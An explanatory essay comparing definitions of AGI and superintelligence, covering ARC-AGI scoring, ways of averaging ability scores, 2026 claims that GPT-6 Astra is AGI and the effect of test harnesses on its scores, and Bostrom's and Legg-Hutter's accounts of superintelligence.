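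Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks try to measure this with puzzles that people find easy and that a system can't have memorized. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden problems, according to Aguilera Briones. The third version, launched in March 2026, gives no instructions, so the player has to work out what to do. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported scores below 1% for the leading models and 100% for people. Newer models have since scored higher.

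Some failures on these puzzles may reflect poor visual perception more than slow learning. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and models then did much worse. On a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text.

The definition has a more basic gap, since it sets no threshold for how efficiently a system must learn to count as AGI. It can also rank a very useful system low. An AI that had absorbed every manual ever written, and learned nothing afterwards, might do most office work well for years. It would struggle when the work changed, and how much that matters depends on how often that happens.

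### Experts against the clock

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) treats AGI as a spectrum. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. Only the experts have a time limit.

A one-second AGI must beat experts at recognizing objects and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI must also beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-month AGI must beat them at projects such as founding a startup or making a scientific discovery. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into shorter parts. He judged in 2023 that existing systems were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and would be one-hour AGIs in a couple of years. He also extended the idea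 to groups of n people working together, which gives a way to define superintelligence.

This definition specifies which humans to compare machines with, and "one-hour AGI by 2025" is a much better forecast than "AGI by 2025". But it works best if tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for machines. A commenter on Ngo's post doubted this. Summarizing a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and so might research on a strange new kind of laser sensor, but the research requires building concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. The commenter expected language models to manage the summary fairly soon but never the research, at least without new kinds of algorithm. Ngo agreed that machines wouldn't become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise guess.

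The theorem-prover supports the commenter's point, although the task it struggles with is different. It finds proofs that had eluded experts for decades but does worse than an ordinary shopkeeper on work that lasts a month. Ngo's test can still classify it by counting the month-long tasks on which it outperforms people, but the value of t no longer shows which tasks it can do. Another commenter pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes far longer than a year and is hard to split into shorter tasks. An AI that could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new one would leave people with work whenever new professions appeared.

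### How averaging decides the answer

Any definition that covers many abilities needs a rule for combining them. Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. It belongs to a larger family called generalized means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the generalized mean with exponent p is:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, in which a strong ability fully makes up for a weak one. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

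One hypothetical system scores 60% on each of ten abilities. Another scores 100% on five of them and 20% on the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60%, but the uneven system's geometric mean is √(1 × 0.2), or about 45%, and its harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/0.2), or about 33%.

| System | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
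| Even | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uneven | 60% | 52% | 45% | 33% | 20% |

If the threshold for AGI were 50%, the even system would pass under every rule, but the uneven one would pass or fail depending on the exponent, even though its abilities stayed the same.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied this to GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a version of the scores in which GPT-5 averages 58% instead of 57%. GPT-5's result drops to 50% at p = 0.5, to 16% at p = 0, and to nearly zero at p = −0.5 and below. Fourati then averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The choice of rule therefore changes GPT-5's measured progress toward AGI from more than half to about a quarter.

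The 24% is less solid than it looks because it depends on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. Using 0.001 would be just as reasonable, since nobody could tell a memory that works 0.1% of the time from one that never works, but it would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 31% and the overall figure from 24% to about 29%.

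Fourati also simulates a model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. That increase seems to exaggerate general progress, but it correctly identifies memory storage as the ability to improve. Khoja and Hiscott similarly say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which is hard to reconcile with a score that adds up ten abilities.

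As further support, Fourati notes that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the second ARC-AGI benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale, and harder puzzles would have moved GPT-5's scores further from 24%.

A better way to choose between the rules is to look at which weaknesses hold back other abilities. Applying the geometric mean within each of the ten abilities cuts GPT-5's auditory score from about 60% to almost nothing, partly because the model had no sense of rhythm or musical judgment. Fourati takes such results as a sign that even 24% is generous. But a system with no sense of rhythm can still understand a customer's order, so the strict rule is wrong here. Poor memory, however, does hold back other abilities. If the theorem-prover forgets what it promised a supplier,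 its skill at mathematics won't help it run the shop, so a rule that lets mathematics make up for memory gives a misleading answer.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. Instead of averaging scores, it takes a system's worst result in each family and grants a level only if those results clear a threshold in every family. A strong result therefore can't make up for a weak one, but someone still has to choose the families and set the thresholds.

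All these rules give the same result for a system that scores 100% on everything, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI. Their results differ for claims such as "halfway to AGI" and for any threshold below 100%. For example, a system could meet Khoja's threshold of 95% with full marks on nine abilities and only slightly more than half marks on memory.

### Should anyone define AGI at all?

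Some researchers think trying to define AGI is a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the concept treats human intelligence as the model of generality, even though human intelligence is specialized. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival and left them poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. On this view, people think their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots.

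Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people never have enough time or memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem to be right about that, but the concept of AGI doesn't require human intelligence to be universal. "Matches people across most or all intellectual tasks" has a clear enough meaning even if those tasks are a small fraction of all possible tasks.

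Their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do important things that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This corrects an omission in definitions that only compare AI with people, which give little or no credit for abilities that people lack. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, just as someone has to decide which work is economically valuable.

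Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states this difficulty mathematically. Majumdar argues that a claim that a system is AGI has no truth value until someone specifies the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. Definitions that leave these out fail. If AGI means solving any problem, it is impossible, since no program can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If AGI means solving any problem on a restricted list, whether a system qualifies depends on which problems are on the list.

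Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. This is mostly a result of using a pass mark. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks and a system succeeds on exactly 95%. Replacing one task in a thousand with one it can't do may be enough to make it fail, even though its average score barely changes. If performance runs from 0 to 100%, swapping 1% of the tasks can't change the average by more than one percentage point. Reporting the score and the mix of tasks, instead of only "AGI" or "not AGI", avoids most of this problem.

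Majumdar also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Testers can still assess a particular system without such a program by trying it on a sample of tasks and accepting some risk of error, as long as they specify the tasks. A driving examiner does the same, watching a candidate drive on a sample of roads without proof that they can handle every road.

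The last objection is that people will go on disagreeing even after everyone has named their tasks. Aguilera Briones compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those of art and politics, whose proper use competent people dispute endlessly. To call something democratic or artistic is partly to praise it, so facts alone don't settle whether the word applies, and "intelligent" works in a similar way. Aguilera Briones does not claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions.

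Aguilera Briones tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition that counts performance on tasks, but not under the DeepMind ladder, the psychometric test or Chollet's approach. It could not be judged under the economic definition without data on how much labor AI had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another judge might reach somewhat different results.

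Contested concepts can still have working definitions. People disagree about what poverty is, but governments set a poverty line because they have to decide who gets help. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. Aguilera Briones recommends explication for AGI and raises questions that people rarely ask about a definition, such as who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who checks the result and who may change the threshold. OpenAI wrote the economic definition and has a commercial interest in when people think it has been met. The psychometric test does better on these questions because anyone with access to a model can try the tasks and check the score by hand.

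## Has AGI already arrived?

By the fall of 2026, several well-informed people thought that AGI already existed. Four academics had argued this in *Nature* in February. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it in March and again in September. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said it was his personal view when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Only the academics set out a definition and argued that current systems meet it.

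### The people who say yes

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that a system needn't be perfect, master every field, work like a brain or surpass people, since nobody expects this of a person before calling them intelligent.

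Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. In February, Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the lower two tiers. AI has since begun to reach the highest tier by proving famous conjectures.

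Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their brief answers to the obvious objections. Language models don't set their own goals, but the Oracle of Delphi also only answered questions. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a single year.

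The chess example is right about chess but less convincing about running a shop, where new suppliers, staff and customers keep turning up. A manager who needed ten years to get used to each of them would go bankrupt in the meantime.

Chen and colleagues also lower the standard they began with when they excuse a system because individuals can't do everything, since no individual can do almost all the tasks that humans can do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone could accept that a model has the broad, flexible competence of a person and still deny that it matches people across most or all intellectual tasks.

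When Huang said in March that AGI had been achieved, he was answering a much narrower question. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that the company didn't have to stay that valuable. He also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could pass Fridman's test by making one briefly popular app and still fail most other tests of AGI.

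On September 6, after Astra's launch, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the chips Astra was trained on, so he had a commercial reason to make the claim.

In April, OpenAI President Greg Brockman thought the company was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to still be uneven in ability, but good enough at its weakest to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Five months later, he ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide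 whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was vaguer about the date and thought that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next model would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

Astra falls somewhat short of the standard he gave in April. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). That is impressive, but a system whose floor covers almost any task should score higher.

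### The people who say no

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied most directly to the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accept that models do well on benchmarks and have solved some open problems in mathematics, but argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, which a high score on a fixed list of tasks can't establish. In their view, Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by weakening the term, and others did the same by defining AGI in terms of economically useful work.

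The history is more complicated than this, because when Gubrud first used the phrase in 1997, he too cared whether a system could take over jobs that otherwise need a human mind. The point about unfamiliar situations is stronger because it leads to the prediction that models should do much worse when their work stops resembling the tests.

Both sides sometimes rely on weak evidence. Marcus opens the reply with a ridiculous mistake by an AI, while OpenAI's supporters point to a single spectacular score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against drawing broad conclusions from either. If machine intelligence has different strengths and weaknesses from ours, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at things that seem obvious to us, so such failures don't disprove general intelligence. An excellent result on one kind of task also doesn't show that a system is good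 at others.

The consultancy Forrester takes a position in between and accuses the skeptics of raising the standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the psychometric definition of AGI, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of these tasks are closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

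The spectacular score came from ARC-AGI-3, the third of François Chollet's tests of efficient learning. It consists of small video games that Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, designed to be unlike existing ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so training on most of the internet is little help.

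A player who finishes a level gets a score that depends on the number of moves:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The scoring makes a small allowance for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.

The human baseline is higher than it sounds. ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games, ten per game, and kept only those that at least two people finished, which is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The hidden games used for official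 scores are harder.

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model. Here, it shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its history the model can see. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal setup. Before each move, the model can read the notes it chose to keep, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves.

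OpenAI's software keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the software condenses it, whereas the shared harness that OpenAI examined in July cut off the oldest part. OpenAI had already tried both changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on a hidden set of games. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's software. The well-known 99.9% score came from a slightly lower setting. Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software when the reasoning setting was "none", so remembering earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

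The 62.7% measures how well a model plays when it must decide for itself what to write down, under the same conditions for every company. The 99.9% measures how well Astra learns a new game with the memory features its developer built for it. Human testers could also remember their own thoughts, so the 99.9% is the better measure of whether Astra learns these games as efficiently as people do.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust special software. In earlier tests, a harness built at Duke University raised the score of the model Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers had developed the harness on a few of the public games, so some of the intelligence behind the higher score was theirs. This objection is much weaker for OpenAI's two settings, because they contain no advice about the games.

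Astra's 62.7% is the right score to compare with those of other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Even at 62.7%, Astra scored far higher than Sol.

With OpenAI's software, Astra at its highest setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they finished.

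ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize also thinks an AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Other tests showed a smaller change. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced, and found that it had got worse at a set of tasks weighted by economic importance.

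### Long jobs, learning and physical work

Like our hypothetical theorem-prover, a real AI has struggled to run a shop. An AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without question. This is only one shop, and human beginners lose money too. It also opened before Astra came out, so a newer model might do better.

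Huxiu also reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, and even 80% reliability is too low for some work, such as paying a shop's rent each month.

Learning on the job is harder to judge. Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of the ARC games, but Huxiu notes that it couldn't carry such inventions from one task to another. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman sees little reason to care whether the model itself has changed if the system writes things down, reads them later and adapts to what its user needs. He is also struck by how much current systems can do with written notes.

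This seems right in principle, but the notes have to be good enough. The standard ARC harness tests this on a small scale, and Astra's score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on the notes it chose to keep. Over several months in a shop, it would have far more to write down and many more chances to leave out an important promise.

There is less evidence on physical tasks. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. Combining the best results of several systems can also make it look as if one of them can do everything. Waymo has compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers, but its cars don't run on Astra. In mathematics, according to OpenAI, its proposed solution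 to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model, and Astra then formalized and checked the proof.

### Verdicts under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest models of late 2026, based mostly on evidence about Astra. "Undecidable" means the definition is too vague, or the evidence too limited, to judge.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict | Main evidence |
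|---|---|---|
| Broad competence like that of an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | Met | Fluent conversation and expert-level answers in many fields |
| Highly autonomous and better than people at most paid work | Not met | Low reliability on long jobs; much paid work is physical |
| At least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Undecidable | No agreed list of tasks or meaning of "most" |
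| No general ability below the human level | Not met | Weak long-term memory and learning from experience |
| Full marks on mental tests designed for people | Probably not met | GPT-5 scored 57%; no published score for newer models |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as people do | Undecidable | Better than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but most skills are untested |
| Beats most experts who have an hour | Undecidable | Strong on checkable work, with too little evidence on other tasks |
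| Beats most experts who have a month | Not met | Astra manages about 12 hours, and only half the time |

Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. The one on paid work assumes that physical jobs count and that "highly autonomous" is meant seriously, as seems to be the case in OpenAI's charter. Someone who counted only work done on a computer could reasonably call the question undecidable. The verdict on general abilities relies partly on Google DeepMind's findings from March, before Astra, that models were worse than average people at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories. Astra's notes may have narrowed that gap, though its score with the standard harness suggests that they haven't closed it. A current model's psychometric score would be well above 57%, but Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks, including for storing new memories.

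### What people would still disagree about

Some of the dispute is about facts. Brockman expects written notes to keep working surprisingly well, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect success on benchmarks to carry over poorly to the real world. Giving the best model a hundred shops to run for a year without human help would provide good evidence on both questions. If most did well, skeptics who had predicted failure would have to change their minds about the model's abilities, and if most went bankrupt, Brockman would have a harder time defending the "AGI era".

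But Chen and colleagues could keep their conclusion even if the model repeatedly went bankrupt, since they don't think general intelligence requires autonomy or fast learning. If the model ran shops successfully, ARC Prize could still ask whether it learns other skills as efficiently as people do. The two would disagree about which abilities the word "AGI" requires, even though they agreed about what the model had done.

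The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. In principle, an enormous table with a prepared reply to every possible typed message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by test results alone, though it matters much less to a shop owner who wants to know whether an AI will make money.

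Huxiu argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived shows that it hasn't, because a system that had crossed the threshold would leave nothing to argue about. That reasoning might hold for the dispute about facts, but Maudlin could still object even if all hundred shops made money.

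## What is superintelligence, and how does it differ from AGI?

An AGI matches people and a superintelligence far exceeds them, so anyone who uses both words has to decide how far beyond people a superintelligence must be. The usual definition, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). The theorem-prover from earlier doesn't qualify because it greatly exceeds people in mathematics but not in other domains, such as shopkeeping. The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, and nobody has attached a number to "greatly".

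### Three ways to exceed people

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, compares them to three ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, which organism.earth quotes, is a computer emulation of a brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought. The thesis would have to be in philosophy or mathematics, though, because a biologist running at that speed would still have to wait for cells to grow.

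A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or group. A research institute with a million AI scientists might be one, if they could divide up a problem and combine their results. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence from the 1990s excluded organizations. His 2014 definition allows groups, but today's organizations don't qualify because none of them far outperforms every existing mind and group.

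A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. Its advantage over us is usually compared to our advantage over other animals. A thousand chimpanzees would not design a suspension bridge, even if they had a thousand years.

The three forms are good at different things. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will be only a little quicker than one. A big retailer is a kind of collective intelligence, but it can't react to a shoplifter any faster than the employee standing there. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks.

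Speed and quality are also hard to separate. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) points out that an agent with more time to think between events usually makes better decisions, which looks like greater intelligence from the outside. If the theorem-prover ran 10,000 times faster, it would have about a week to think during every minute of a supplier's phone call. That should stop it from giving discounts too readily. But its forgetting might get worse, because it would have done about 27 years' worth of thinking since a promise made yesterday.

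### Beating a whole research field

Most definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with individuals, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June, revised in November, compares it with organizations. The report defines AGI modestly, as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" level on DeepMind's earlier scale. A superintelligence has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every area of human activity. This excludes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go.

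They chose such a high threshold partly for convenience. One AI system may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and it is hard to decide whether to count them as one mind or many. That decision hardly matters if the system has to outperform a large group anyway.

Genewein and colleagues suggest picturing the group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. That is roughly an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. They limit the technology to that of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. With good enough tools, people could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, in which case no machine could ever outperform them. They also credit the human group with the best it could achieve by any method, whether through teamwork or through one brilliant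 member.

The standard can be turned into a rate of work. If N experts work for T years and the machine needs t years to do as well, then:

expert-years per year = N × T ÷ t

Over ten years, 20,000 experts do 200,000 expert-years of work. A machine that did the same work in ten years would complete 20,000 expert-years per year, and one that did it in one year would complete 200,000.

This number is easier to picture than "far exceeds", but it measures only quantity. Einstein developed special relativity largely alone in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, and twenty thousand competent physicists might not have arrived at it in ten years. Expert-years are a reasonable unit for work like designing an airliner, which can be divided into thousands of parts, but not for problems that depend on a single idea.

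### Would a million copies of an AGI be enough?

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital minds have over brains. Current models can read several books in seconds and memorize large parts of the internet. A program can move to a better computer, which a brain can't do. Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause the copies or start more of them. Identical AI systems can also, in principle, share what one of them learns by passing on the changes that learning made inside the model, while human surgeons each have to learn a new technique for themselves.

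All these advantages grow with computing power. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or in some cases run the same copies faster. People also benefit from faster computers, but only indirectly and less than AI systems do. Hardware also has a lot of room to improve. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom put the speed of digital components at ten million times that of neurons.

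Suppose a company builds an AI as good as a human expert and runs a million copies. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so a copy working nonstop at human speed does the work of about 4.4 people. A million copies would supply 4.4 million expert-years per year, 22 times the faster rate calculated above. About 46,000 copies would match that rate. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence, even though no single copy is smarter than a human.

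The calculation assumed experts, but the AGI in question is only as capable as a median adult. A million median adults can't do the work of a few thousand cryptographers, however long they work. One reply is that the first AGI will already be far above human level at many things, because today's systems are. Another is that a developer can train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it, so a million copies need not stay generalists for long.

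It is less clear that the copies would cooperate well. Human groups benefit from diversity because their members know different things and make different mistakes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can benefit in this way. If the theorem-prover fails to keep track of a commitment it made to a supplier, a million copies of it may all make the same mistake, and then none could correct the others.

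A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* raised a more general doubt. By the commenter's estimate, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much, so total advances stayed roughly flat. The commenter blamed how science is organized, arguing that researchers in a field can pay attention to only so many papers. A physicist who works on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, instead blamed the increasing difficulty of the problems. The physicist said the first graphene experiments were simple enough for many people to do, and each one since has been much harder than the last.

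It matters a lot which of them is right. Limited attention should limit AI systems much less than people, since a model can read a whole field's output in minutes. But if the remaining problems are harder, a million copies of a model would face the same difficulty as a million scientists. They would still get more done than we do, but a million times the workforce might make only a few times as many discoveries.

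If running many copies of an AGI is enough to produce superintelligence, the step from one to the other is largely a matter of buying chips, and using the two words interchangeably is only a small mistake. Otherwise, AGI could be in every office for years without anything outperforming a good research field.

### A measure with no threshold

The DeepMind report borrows its picture of intelligence from an older piece of mathematics. Two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed a formal measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula:

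Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, meaning a world together with a rule for handing out rewards. Chess is one, with a reward for winning.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
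- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments: a coin-guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10 (real programs are much longer). The coin game then has a weight of 1/8 and chess 1/1,024. A computer that plays perfect chess but can do nothing else scores 1/1,024. A crude learner that collects half the available reward in the coin game and loses every game of chess scores 1/16, which is 64 times as much. *Universal Intelligence* likewise ranks the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple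 learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want the measure to favor agents that say 10, and giving simple environments more weight does this on average.

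*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another, more practical reason for doubt is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would take very few bits to describe, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference is small for any reasonable language. Genewein and colleagues, who include both of them, concede that the choice of language may matter in practice.

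The result is always a number between 0 and 1, with no threshold at the human level. An agent that gets slightly better in a few environments gets a slightly higher score. Nobody knows what a person would score. *Universal Intelligence* suggests that the score may not be very high compared with those of some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialized for processing what we see and hear. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and concludes that, averaged over all possible problems, the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any human, though it calls this "somewhat controversial". Most people would take this as a sign that an average over all possible problems isn't what they mean by intelligence, since they care about a small and unusual selection of problems, such as curing diseases and running shops.

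AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score on the scale by construction. It first treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world it is in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it drops the descriptions that no longer fit and adjusts the odds on the rest. Then it works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It explores when exploring is likely to increase later reward, and stops when it has learned enough.

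Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward either. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly increasing amounts of it to keep improving steadily. AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because its models of the world include only computable things and AIXI is not computable.

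Genewein and colleagues use all this more as an illustration than as a measurement. They argue that if intelligence is a continuum and superintelligence lies far above AGI, they don't need to say exactly where either begins. That is reasonable in a discussion of how AI might develop, but it wouldn't help someone who had to decide whether a particular system counted as AGI or superintelligence.

### The same system under three names

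The mathematics doesn't fix the line between AGI and superintelligence, so people have put it in different places. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sets a very high bar for AGI itself. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help, which no human can do. Aguirre asks readers to imagine one person with the combined abilities of the ten most capable people they know of, who also speaks 100 languages and never gets tired.

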